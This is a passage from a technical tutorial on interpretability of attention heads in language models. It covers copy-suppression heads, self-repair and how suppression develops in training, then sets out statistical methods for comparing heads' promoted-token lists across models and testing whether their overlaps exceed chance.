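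Copy suppression gives a reason why L10H7 lowers the correct name. The name movers predict a name that already appears in the text, and L10H7 lowers tokens that are predicted this way. This can only hurt the prediction in this task, where the copied name is always correct, but confident copies are often wrong in ordinary text, so lowering them reduces the loss on average.

The same explanation covers another type of head. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and suppress whatever came after it. McDougall and colleagues measured this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where names and grammar play no part. L10H7 scored highest of all the heads in GPT-2 Small on both this measure and name suppression, so the two tasks had revealed the same behaviour in one head.

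### Self-repair

Copy suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret because it can cause self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the effect of removing an earlier one. The earlier example, in which later heads subtracted most of what an early head added to "bottom", is another case of self-repair. When a researcher removes the name movers, the negative heads have almost nothing left to suppress. The removal therefore appears less damaging than the name movers' direct scores would suggest, even though no other component has taken over their job.

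McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in this task comes from each later head c as

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where x_c is the head's contribution to the logit difference before the removal of the three name movers, y_c is its contribution afterwards, and the sum runs over all later components. The two negative heads together account for 39%.

Much of the rest comes from the backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way. When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less. Backup heads raise the logits of the names they attend to. Without the name movers, the negative heads therefore suppress "John" less and the backup heads copy it more. The component of the name movers' output along the output vector of "John" only partly explains the negative heads' response, and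 it hardly affects most of the backup heads.

Suppressing heads can compensate for each other too. If L10H7 doesn't suppress a copied token, the model still predicts that token strongly going into layer 11, where L11H10 then suppresses it more. The effect of removing either head alone can therefore understate how much the model relies on suppression.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

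L10H7 also appears in research on whether models answer from what they have learned or from what a prompt claims. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts like "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model usually repeated the falsehood. The two heads that counteracted this were the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10. Increasing their attention to the false word made the model give the true answer more often.

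Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated this experiment and asked whether such heads suppress falsehoods or any copied word. With normal attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by 10, the number rose to 5,274. When they multiplied it by 100, the number fell to 70 because the model began to produce unrelated words.

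They then changed the prompts to state the truth, so that copying would give the right answer. In GPT-2, the share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. In Pythia-6.9B, where they used three heads that also seemed to promote facts, it fell below 70% at a factor of 10. The model mostly output "the" or "also" instead. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, increasing their attention should have made no difference.

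This supports general copy suppression. But the test is better evidence about what the heads write than about when they write it, because the researchers forced the heads to attend to the word. It doesn't show whether the heads would attend as strongly to a true statement as to a false one without that intervention.

Another result weakens the idea that these heads help the model recall facts. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could find it without recalling the fact. With attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the stated falsehood. Suppressing the false word makes another answer more likely, but some other part of the model or the prompt has to supply that answer.

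The effect also varies with the subject matter, especially in the larger model. Head 5 in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B favours the copied falsehood when the answer is a place, and the fact when the answer is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero (0.03), so an analyst who looked only at the average would probably dismiss it, even though it has a large effect on individual prompts.

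### Suppressive relations

Copying is only one of the relations that a head might suppress. Elhelo and Geva's relation score can measure the others if an analyst reverses the signs in each row. A pair (s, t) then counts when t is among the top k tokens of −m_s. For example, (France, Paris) would count if "Paris" were among the head's k lowest-ranked tokens when it attends to "France". Elhelo and Geva found that 20% to 36% of the heads they classified carried a suppressive relation. Analysts who read only the tops of lists would miss these relations.

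A head can have both kinds of relation at once. The head in the earlier two-dimensional example promotes the capital of the country it attends to and suppresses the country's own name. It would score 1 for the relation between countries and capitals and 1 for suppressing copies, and neither score alone describes it.

Suppressive relation scores, like ordinary ones, can reflect mere similarity between token vectors. A head that suppresses copies might lower "Paris" along with "France" because their vectors are similar. L10H7 lowers whole families of related tokens, so this is a realistic concern. Scoring the matrix −I in place of the head's W_OV would show how much of a suppressive relation comes from similarity alone.

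### When suppression develops

McDougall and colleagues offered three possible reasons why training produces negative heads. The heads may curb overconfidence, since L10H7 spreads the model's predictions over more tokens, whereas most heads concentrate them. They may correct early components that copy too readily. Or they may offset a side effect of using one matrix for embedding and unembedding, which biases a model toward repeating the current token. The third reason can't fully explain negative heads, because Pythia has separate matrices and still contains weaker cases of copy suppression.

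If suppression exists to correct copying, copying should develop first or at the same time. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested this on versions of Pythia models saved at different points in training. They used the same type of sentence as Wang and colleagues, in which the right answer is the name that appears once. They scored a model as correct if it gave that name a higher logit than the name that appears twice.

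Early in training, the models do worse than chance at choosing the right name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 160M prefers the right name in 32% of sentences, although its general predictions are improving at the time. Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 of its 144 heads that contribute to the error. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, so the heads were copying the name they read.

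They also found the head that does most to lower the repeated name in the finished model, head 9 in layer 8, and traced it backwards:

| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Direct score for the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

When the model makes the most errors, the head barely attends to the repeated name, and the name would not stand out in the head's token list. A thousand steps later, the head attends to the name more strongly, the name would stand out in the list, and the model's errors have begun to fall.

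Dahiya and Blondin then put the finished head's weights into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. The equivalent figures were 68% for the 410M model and 41% for the 1B model. Suppression is therefore a large part, but not all, of what the early models lack.

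In two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained separately, the head that later suppresses the repeated name also had almost no effect early in training. Dahiya and Blondin's detailed account covers only the three Pythia models, and they don't claim to know why copying comes first. Their result fits the idea that suppression corrects copying, but the order in which the two develop can't establish a cause.

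The Pythia heads may not do quite what L10H7 does. On sentences of this type, L10H7 suppresses the correct name because the model is predicting it, whereas the Pythia heads suppress the incorrect name. Dahiya and Blondin chose the Pythia heads for their effect on the answer and did not test whether they respond to the model's predictions, as L10H7 does.

### Suppression without low scores

A model can also change its answer without any head giving the original answer a negative score. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, an average of 37% to 71% of originally correct answers stayed the same when the question was negated. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both current at the time.

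In Gemma 3-12B, head 13 in layer 31 helps retrieve the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". When the model answers a negated question correctly, the head's attention to these words falls from 36% to 9%. When the model wrongly repeats its original answer, that attention falls only from 38% to 17%. The drop means that the head promotes "Madrid" less, not that it pushes "Madrid" down, though Yoon and colleagues call it suppression.

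If negating the question cuts the head's attention to "Spain" to a quarter, the token scores that come from "Spain" also shrink to a quarter. Their signs and order stay the same, so "Madrid" can top the list for both questions. To find this kind of suppression, an analyst has to subtract the head's output on the original question from its output on the negated one and project the difference onto the vocabulary, where "Madrid" should rank near the bottom.

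Weaker retrieval alone is seldom enough to change the answer. In cases where Gemma wrongly repeated its original answer, Yoon and colleagues removed everything the selected heads contributed from the answer-related words, and the model still gave that answer 95% of the time. Doubling the changes that negation causes in certain feed-forward neurons, which promote alternatives such as "Paris", reduced this to 59%. These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was, so the model is especially likely to fail when the alternative they promote most is the answer it should avoid.

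## Measuring how similar two models' token lists are

A head in GPT-2 Small and a head in Llama-3.1 8B could both promote capital cities and still have quite different token lists, because the two models divide text into different tokens and Llama-3.1's vocabulary is more than twice as large. An analyst has to put the lists into a common vocabulary before measuring how similar they are.

The lists also have to come from the same procedure. Since a head's largest entries and its salient ones barely overlapped in GPT-2 XL, comparing one model's largest entries with another's salient ones could show almost no similarity even if the heads were identical. A safer method is to compare the rows of M for the same source token, such as "France", and average the similarity over many source tokens. If the lists come from real text, both models should process the same text.

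### Matching vocabularies

Token lists from models with the same tokenizer, such as the Pythia models, can be compared directly. For other pairs, the simplest approach is to keep only the tokens that occur in both vocabularies. The analyst should do this before taking the top k, because discarding unshared tokens afterwards would leave lists of unequal length.

This restriction hides words that are a single token in only one of the models. If a head in Llama-3.1 promotes "water", "Wasser" and "agua" but GPT-2 has only the English word as a single token, the head will look as if it works only in English. Counting how many of the original top k tokens remain would show how much is lost.

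Many tokens fail to match only because tokenizers mark spaces differently. GPT-2 and many newer models put a special character at the start of a token that follows a space, though not always the same character. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, puts "##" in front of tokens that continue a word. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) removed all these markers, so that every version of "house" became the same token.

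Removing the markers also removes the information about whether a token starts a word, so the ending of "readable" becomes identical to the word "able". The GPT-2 Medium neuron that raises tokens with a leading space and lowers the others would no longer have a visible pattern. Converting all markers to one convention preserves the distinction but produces fewer matches than removing them.

Ignoring case merges "The" with "the", but also "May" with "may" and "Polish" with "polish". Merging word forms treats "prison" and "prisons" as one item, which suits a head that suppresses a word together with its variants. For a head that turns singular nouns into plurals or verbs into the past tense, merging would erase the difference between the source and output tokens, so the head would appear to copy.

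Merged tokens need a single score. Taking the highest score among the variants gives words with many variants more chances to reach the top of the list. Taking the average can push a word down the list if the head promotes only one of its variants.

After removing the markers, Shani and colleagues calculated the Jaccard index for each pair of tokenizers. Most families overlapped substantially, often by more than 60%, but BERT shared less than 16% with any other family. They used the versions of BERT whose vocabulary is all lower case, and their cleaning did not change case, so ignoring case might have raised this figure.

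The 60% can't apply to every pair, because unequal sizes limit the Jaccard index. They list 50,000 tokens for GPT and 256,000 for Gemma, so even if Gemma's vocabulary contained all of GPT's, the index would be only 0.20. Cleaning changes the sizes, but it would have to shrink Gemma's vocabulary far more than GPT's to bring that pair above 60%. For Llama and Qwen, with about 128,000 and 152,000 tokens, the limit is 0.84. To judge how much would be lost by keeping only shared tokens, an analyst should look at the fraction of each vocabulary that remains.

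The same k also covers a smaller fraction of a larger vocabulary. The top 50 tokens are 0.10% of GPT-2's vocabulary but 0.04% of Llama-3.1's, where 0.10% would be about 130 tokens. When Elhelo and Geva raised k from 10 to 25 for Llama-3.1, they kept the fraction nearly constant at 0.02%. Matching the fraction isn't always right, because a head that promotes the months has twelve words to promote in any vocabulary, even if a larger one contains more spellings of them.

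Ranking only the tokens that both vocabularies contain makes k the same fraction of the ranked tokens for both models. But the 50th shared token might be 150th in Llama's full list, where the head's effect could be much weaker.

### Measures based on shared tokens

Here are the ten most promoted tokens of two made-up heads, after matching:

| Rank | Head in model A | Head in model B |
|---|---|---|
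| 1 | Paris | Paris |
| 2 | London | Rome |
| 3 | Rome | Tokyo |
| 4 | Madrid | Athens |
| 5 | Berlin | London |
| 6 | Vienna | Delhi |
| 7 | Cairo | Dublin |
| 8 | Tokyo | Cairo |
| 9 | Lima | Seoul |
| 10 | Oslo | Prague |

The lists share five tokens: "Paris", "London", "Rome", "Cairo" and "Tokyo". Writing A and B for the two sets, the Jaccard index is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 5 / 15 = 0.33

and the overlap coefficient is

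|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|) = 5 / 10 = 0.50

If both lists have k tokens and share s of them, the Jaccard index is s/(2k − s). Two lists of 50 that share five tokens have an index of 5/95, or 0.053, even though they have a tenth of their tokens in common. An index of 0.5 requires the lists to share two thirds of their tokens. When all the lists are the same length, the shared count, the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient give different values but rank pairs in the same order.

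The overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index can disagree when the lists differ in length. Suppose merging word forms reduces one list of ten tokens to four words, all of which are among the other list's ten words. The overlap coefficient is 1.0, but the Jaccard index is 0.4. The overlap coefficient is useful for finding a short list contained in a longer one, but it can make a list of only two or three items look like a perfect match.

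### Measures that use the order

None of these measures would change if the tokens on either list were in a different order. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, gives more weight to agreement near the top:

RBO = ((1 − p) / p) · Σ_d p^d · |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

Here A_d and B_d are the first d tokens of each list, and d runs from 1 to infinity. The fraction on the right is the agreement at depth d, the share of the first d tokens that the lists have in common. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights fall.

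The parameter p can be thought of as the probability that someone reading down both lists continues to the next rank. This reader looks at 1/(1 − p) ranks on average, which is 5, 10 or 20 for p = 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. For lists of 50 tokens, p = 0.98 would be a natural choice.

In the example, the agreement at depths 1 to 10 is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 3/7, 5/8, 5/9 and 1/2. With p = 0.9, these ten depths contribute 0.40 to the sum. The rest depends on what comes below rank 10, and there are several ways to deal with this:

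- If the lists never share another token, the result is 0.50, the lowest possible value.
- If they share as many tokens as possible from rank 11 onwards, it is 0.72.
- If the agreement stays at 1/2, it is 0.57. This extrapolated value is what people usually report, according to Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*.

Some software reports lower and upper limits instead of the extrapolated value. The toolkit in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025), for example, would give 0.50 and 0.72 for this pair. A head has a score for every token, so an analyst can make the gap between the limits negligible by comparing longer lists. With p = 0.9, the depths beyond 100 carry less than 0.003% of the total weight.

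The result also depends on p. The extrapolated value is 0.63 with p = 0.8 and 0.54 with p = 0.95, because these lists agree more near the top. A small p also makes the measure sensitive to a single token. With p = 0.9, two lists that share only their first token still score 0.26. If many heads have the same common word at the top, they will all look somewhat similar.

Another approach is to count the pairs of tokens that the two lists put in a different order. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, adapted Kendall's tau, a standard measure for complete rankings, to lists that contain only some of the same items. They consider every pair of tokens that appear on at least one list:

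- If both tokens are on both lists, the pair adds 1 to the distance when the lists order them differently. In the example, this happens for London and Rome, London and Tokyo, and Cairo and Tokyo.
- If both tokens are on one list and only one of them is on the other, the pair adds 1 when the token missing from the other list is ranked higher. "Madrid" is above "Cairo" on the first list, but the second list contains only "Cairo", so this pair counts. There are ten such pairs.
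- If each list contains a different one of the two tokens, the pair adds 1. There are 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs, including Madrid and Athens.
- If both tokens are on one list and neither is on the other, as with Madrid and Berlin, the second list gives no information about their order. The pair adds a penalty q between 0 and 1. There are 20 such pairs.

The distance is therefore 3 + 10 + 25 + 20q. It is 38 with q = 0, which assumes that the unseen orders agree, and 48 with q = 1/2, which treats either order as equally likely. Two lists of ten tokens with none in common have a distance of 100 with q = 0 and 145 with q = 1/2. For token lists, the full scores again give the unseen orders, so the analyst needs q only when ignoring everything below rank k.

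### When the measures disagree

The table compares the example with four other pairs of ten-token lists. RBO is the extrapolated value with p = 0.9.

| Pair of lists | Shared | Jaccard | Overlap coefficient | RBO | Distance, q = 0 | Distance, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 38 | 48 |
| Same ten tokens in reverse order | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 45 | 45 |
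| Same first five in the same order, last five different | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 25 | 35 |
| First five different, same last five in the same order | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 75 | 85 |
| Nothing shared | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100 | 145 |

The reversed lists are the most similar by the Jaccard index, but the lists with the same first five tokens are more similar by both measures that use the order. Fagin and colleagues consider measures that ignore order inadequate because two reversed lists would count as very close.

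Even the choice of q can change which pair is closer. The example pair is closer together than the reversed lists when q = 0 but further apart when q = 1/2. Fagin and colleagues prove that the distances they propose differ by at most constant factors, whatever the length of the lists. A constant factor is still enough to reverse a close comparison like this one.

Token order may not always matter when comparing lists. The order depends partly on the lengths of the tokens' output vectors, which can differ between models. If two heads both promote the twelve months, it probably doesn't matter that one ranks "October" first and the other "June". The difference between rank 1 and rank 10 matters more when a head is supposed to supply a particular answer, such as "Paris" for "France".

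Ties make the order less reliable. They are common in lists ranked by how many prompts put a token in the top five, because many tokens have the same count. Low-precision scores can also tie, because a format like bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, has no value between 8 and 8.0625.

If software breaks ties by a token's position in the vocabulary, tied tokens appear in the same order on both lists, which makes the lists look more similar than they are. Corsi and Urbano found this effect in search results, where tied documents were common. Breaking ties at random removes the bias but adds noise. One of their solutions averages the agreement over every possible order of the tied items. If three tokens tie for ranks 4 to 6, for example, each counts as two thirds of a token in the first five, because two thirds of the possible orders place it there.

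### Correlation over the whole vocabulary

All these measures ignore most of the vocabulary or give it very little weight. The Pearson correlation uses every score:

r = Σ_w (a_w − ā)(b_w − b̄) / √(Σ_w (a_w − ā)² · Σ_w (b_w − b̄)²)

Here a_w and b_w are the two heads' scores for token w, and ā and b̄ are their averages over the vocabulary. Correlation can find similarities that the lists miss, and miss similarities that the lists show. Two made-up pairs of heads with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens illustrate this:

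| What both heads do | Unrelated variation in each head (standard deviation) | Correlation | Tokens shared by the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to the same half of the vocabulary and subtract 0.1 from the rest | 0.1 | 0.50 | About 0.1 |
| Add 5 to the same 50 tokens | 1 | 0.02 | About 41 |

Both heads in the first pair might slightly favour tokens that begin with a space. This shared preference is spread over so many tokens that chance determines which ones reach the top 50. In the second pair, the heads promote the same small group of words, but those words are only a thousandth of the vocabulary, and the unrelated variation in the other 49,950 scores outweighs them.

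A high correlation can also come from a direction in the stream that affects the scores of all tokens. Suppose U gives common words higher scores than rare words along some direction. Any head that writes partly along this direction will have scores that partly follow word frequency. If this pattern accounts for half the variance in each of two heads' scores, and the rest of their scores are unrelated, their scores will have a correlation of 0.5, or −0.5 if the heads write in opposite directions along it. Subtracting each list's average removes a constant added to every token's score but not a pattern like this.

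To reduce the problem, an analyst can subtract each token's average score over all the heads in its model before calculating the correlation. Adjusting the output vectors also helps with some of it. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, subtract the average output vector from each token's vector and scale the result to length 1 before using it to label heads. They found that the scaling made less interpretable tokens less prominent. It removes the advantage of long vectors, but tokens can still point in similar directions. (The Projection Kernel itself compares the spaces that heads read from and write to, without using the vocabulary. It requires both heads to use the same internal coordinates, so it can't be applied directly to separately trained models.)

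### Comparing promoted and suppressed tokens

Analysts should compare the promoted and suppressed lists separately. If they combined each head's ten highest and ten lowest tokens into one set, a head that promotes capitals and suppresses countries would match a head that does the reverse.

Comparing only top with top and bottom with bottom can miss this kind of relationship. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the heads with W_OV = 2I and W_OV = −2I have opposite scores. When both attend to "France", each head's top token is the other's bottom token, so the analyst should also compare top with bottom. The correlation between their full rows is −1, which also shows the reversal.

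Singular vectors and subheads have arbitrary signs, so a reversed list may come from an otherwise identical component. In a row of M, however, a reversal means that one head promotes the tokens that the other suppresses.

Sometimes only one of the crosswise comparisons shows an overlap. For example, if one head copies names and another suppresses copies, the top of the first head's list will match the bottom of the second's, but there is no reason for the tokens that the first head suppresses to match the ones that the second promotes.

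### Deciding which heads to compare

Head 5 in layer 3 of one model doesn't correspond to head 5 in layer 3 of another. Head numbers are arbitrary, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and swapping two of them doesn't change what the model does. A head's layer is a better guide to finding its match in another model, but it isn't reliable. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), when Pythia models are trained from different random seeds, heads that attend to the previous token appear at a similar point in training but not consistently in the same place.

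The alternative is to calculate the similarity S_ij between every head i in one model and every head j in the other, and use these values to pair the heads. Suppose that each model has three heads with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The simplest rule is to match each head to the most similar head in the other model. This matches A1, A2 and A3 to B1. Several heads in one model can therefore correspond to the same head in the other, which may be correct if they share a function. But the result depends on the direction of the comparison, because starting from the other model matches B2 to A1 and B3 to A3. The rule also matches A3 to B1 even though their similarity is only 0.20. The more heads there are to choose from, the higher the similarity of the best match will be by chance.

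Two heads are a mutual best match when each is the other's closest match. Only A1 and B1 meet this condition. This rule avoids many weak pairs, but it leaves out A2, which has a similarity of 0.50 to B1.

One-to-one assignment gives each head a different partner and chooses the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible:

maximize Σ_i S_i,π(i)

where π(i) is the partner of head i. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying all of them. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.15. Keeping A1 with B1 would give a total of only 0.80. The best assignment therefore breaks up the most similar pair, and it pairs A3 with B3 despite their similarity of 0.10.

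An analyst can discard assigned pairs below some minimum similarity. Some heads will be unpaired anyway if the models have different numbers of heads. For example, assigning the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B would leave at least 880 Llama heads unpaired. One-to-one assignment also can't represent a function that one model performs with one head and the other splits between two.

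S_ij could also be based on where heads attend, which *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares when models read the same text. This works for models with different internal coordinates and could distinguish two heads that promote the same tokens in different situations, but it doesn't compare what the heads output.

### Aligning separately trained BERT models

Dar and colleagues tested whether the vocabulary can be used to compare separately trained models. They took two models from MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, and projected each model's weight vectors onto the vocabulary using that model's own embedding matrix. Then they calculated the Pearson correlation between every projected vector from one model and every projected vector from the other.

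They grouped these correlations by layer, averaged their absolute values for each pair of layers, and used the Hungarian algorithm to assign each layer of one model to a layer of the other. They did this separately for the query, key, value and output weights of the attention heads and for the input and output weights of the feed-forward layers.

For every type of weight, each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. When Dar and colleagues compared the weights directly, without projecting them, the matches looked random. Other pairs of models gave the same results.

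It is easy to see why the raw weights might fail. Suppose that model B is a copy of model A whose internal coordinates have been rotated by a matrix R. Leaving normalization aside, a weight vector w_A becomes w_B = w_A·R, and the output matrix becomes U_B = Rᵀ·U_A. The numbers in w_A and w_B may look completely unrelated, but

w_B · U_B = w_A · R · Rᵀ · U_A = w_A · U_A

so their token scores are identical. Separately trained models aren't exact rotations of each other, but they have no reason to choose the same coordinates either.

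The result is more surprising for BERT than it would be for GPT-2, because BERT applies an additional nonlinear layer before its output matrix. The alignment worked even though Dar and colleagues' method assumes there is no such layer and multiplies internal vectors directly by the output matrix, which leaves out part of how BERT makes predictions.

However, the experiment matched layers, not heads. Each layer of these models has 768 output vectors from its attention heads, so the average covers 768 × 768 pairs. Even if every vector had a perfect counterpart in the other model, those 768 matches would add only 0.0013 to the average. The average mostly measures whether two layers write to the vocabulary in broadly similar ways. Two layers could match because both favour common words, for example, even if none of their heads do the same thing. To find matching heads, an analyst would have to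 keep each pair's similarity instead of averaging them, and pair the heads directly.

Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to pass information from one model to another. They took the residual stream from an intermediate layer of GPT-2 Medium, which they had not fine-tuned, and multiplied it by U_A·U_B⁺ to translate it into token scores and then into the coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. They then fed the result, without further training, into the three layers of the smallest GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. In three of 11 attempts, the combined model classified about 70% of reviews correctly when the stream came from one of the upper layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The other eight attempts did not do clearly better than chance, so the translation preserves some useful information, but not reliably.

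## Testing whether an overlap exceeds chance

Two lists of 50 tokens that share five have a Jaccard index of only 0.053. This overlap could be strong evidence that the two heads are related, or no evidence at all, depending on how many tokens unrelated heads would share. A null model is an explicit assumption about how much two lists would overlap if the heads shared no function. The simplest one treats each list as a random draw from the whole vocabulary. It is easy to calculate, but it can make chance overlaps look millions of times rarer than they are.

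Published studies of attention heads have used random matrices, shuffled pairs and randomly chosen heads as comparisons. None of the studies described so far used the hypergeometric test or corrected for the number of head pairs, though both are standard statistical methods. The head-pair counts below are worked examples, not published results.

### The hypergeometric test

Keep the list from head A fixed, and suppose that head B's list is a random draw of k_B different tokens from a vocabulary of N. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r items from n. There are C(N, k_B) possible lists for B. A list that shares exactly x tokens with A must contain x of A's k_A tokens and k_B − x of the other N − k_A tokens. The probability of sharing exactly x tokens is therefore

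P(X = x) = C(k_A, x) · C(N − k_A, k_B − x) / C(N, k_B)

If the overlap is due to chance, the number of shared tokens, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution. Each token on B's list has probability k_A/N of also being on A's list, so the average number of shared tokens is k_A·k_B/N. The p-value for s shared tokens is the probability of sharing s or more, the sum of P(X = x) over x ≥ s.

Two lists of 50 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 share an average of 2,500/50,257, or 0.05, tokens. The probability that they share five or more is 1.6 in a billion.

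Suppose that in practice the lists draw on only 2,000 tokens. The average number of shared tokens rises to 1.25, and the probability of sharing five or more rises to 0.72%, or one pair in 138, which is over four million times the earlier probability. The Poisson approximation gives 0.91%, so the exact formula is worth using.

| Tokens shared | Probability, whole vocabulary | Probability, pool of 2,000 |
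|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.9% | 72% |
| 3 or more | 0.0018% | 13% |
| 5 or more | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.72% |
| 8 or more | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0021% |

### Why the same tokens keep appearing

Real lists don't have a sharp boundary at 2,000 tokens, but some tokens appear on far more lists than others. If token t appears on a fraction p_t of the lists in one model and q_t in the other, two heads picked at random, one from each model, have Σ_t p_t·q_t tokens in common on average.

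A few recurring tokens can raise this average sharply. Suppose that 20 tokens each appear on a fifth of the lists in each model, and that random tokens fill the remaining places. The 20 tokens add 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 to the average, which rises from 0.05 to 0.84. Lists drawn at random from a pool of about 3,000 tokens would have the same average overlap. An analyst can estimate this effective pool size for real models by dividing k² by the average overlap between their heads. It is only a rough guide to the tail probabilities, which also depend on how unevenly the tokens recur.

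Some tokens recur because they are common words. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) projects whole-passage vectors from the final layers of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models onto the vocabulary. For a passage about the logit lens, Mistral's top six tokens were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and".

To find out where these tokens come from, they estimated how often each token occurs in an open collection of training text. They then used the pseudo-inverse of U to build a vector whose logits approximate the logarithms of these frequencies. They removed one singular direction of U at a time from this vector and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing the directions with the largest and smallest singular values changed these logits by far the most, and it affected rare and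 randomly chosen tokens much less. When Wu and colleagues removed the directions at both extremes from the passage vectors, Mistral's top tokens included "hidden", "activation" and "lens".

This suggests that any head whose output lies partly along these directions will promote or suppress common tokens, whatever else it does. But the evidence concerns the final output, where a high score for "the" may be a good prediction of the next word. Common words also don't dominate every model's lists, since words such as "of" and "that" have unusually short output vectors in GPT-2 Small. An analyst could remove these directions from the heads' outputs and see how much of the overlap remains. This test shouldn't replace the original comparison, because removing the directions could also erase the function of a head that supplies common words.

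Tokens with long output vectors are another source of overlap, because they tend to appear at the top or bottom of many rows. Undertrained tokens, which the model hardly ever saw in training, can be extreme cases. A tokenizer may contain such "glitch" tokens, and they can cause garbled output. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) provides automatic methods for finding them in many open models. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2024) catalogued 7,895 of them and detected new ones by looking for clusters among the embeddings. Clustering also affects token lists, since tokens with similar output vectors get similar scores and tend to enter a list together.

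In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into simpler directions by searching for directions whose token scores have high kurtosis. The search often ended at glitch tokens with extreme vector lengths, so they had to exclude known glitch tokens before starting. Glitch tokens could affect results for heads too, because a head's output passes through the same U. Models that share a tokenizer may also share many undertrained tokens, which would then count as matches between models.

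### Near-duplicate tokens

The hypergeometric test also assumes that sharing one token barely changes the chance that the lists share another. Elhelo and Geva's table lists five GPT-2 tokens for "school" that differ only in capitalization and a leading space. Two heads that both promote the word may share several of these tokens, even though they have only one word in common.

As an extreme case, suppose that the vocabulary consisted of 10,051 words with five variants each, and that all five variants always entered a list together. A list of 50 tokens would then contain ten words. Two lists would still share 0.05 tokens on average, but one shared word would give them five shared tokens. As a result, 1% of pairs would share at least five tokens, compared with 1.6 in a billion if tokens were drawn individually. If the lists drew on only 400 of these words, or 2,000 tokens, the proportion would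 rise to 23%.

Merging the variants before the comparison removes much of this dependence, but some remains because related words such as "Paris" and "France" also have similar vectors.

### What a null model should hold fixed

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily an analysis can find a pattern in a model that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The 2025 paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and compared the model's internal activity with whether each review was positive. Several components had correlations with p < 0.05 because the analysis deliberately did not correct for the number of components tested.

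A correction would probably remove those results. The harder case, according to the paper, is an effect that is large compared with pure chance but no larger than in a randomized network. For token lists, the analyst therefore has to decide which features of the real model the baseline should keep.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled token labels | The scores on each list | The relationships between token vectors |
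| Fully random model | The architecture and the tokenizer | Everything the model learned, including E and U |
| Random matrix in place of W_OV | The trained E and U | The head's rank, singular values and directions |
| Random matrix with the same singular values | E, U, the rank and the singular values | The directions the head reads from and writes to |
| Unrelated heads from the same layers | The general habits of trained heads in those layers | The particular functions of the two heads |
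| Shuffled pairings | All the lists of both heads | Which lists belong to the same source token |

Shuffling token labels assigns a head's scores to random tokens. The test is no stricter than the hypergeometric test, even though it preserves the mean, skew and kurtosis of the scores, because both treat every token as equally likely to be in the top 50. Both therefore give the same probability, 1.6 in a billion, but shuffling is slower because it takes thousands of runs.

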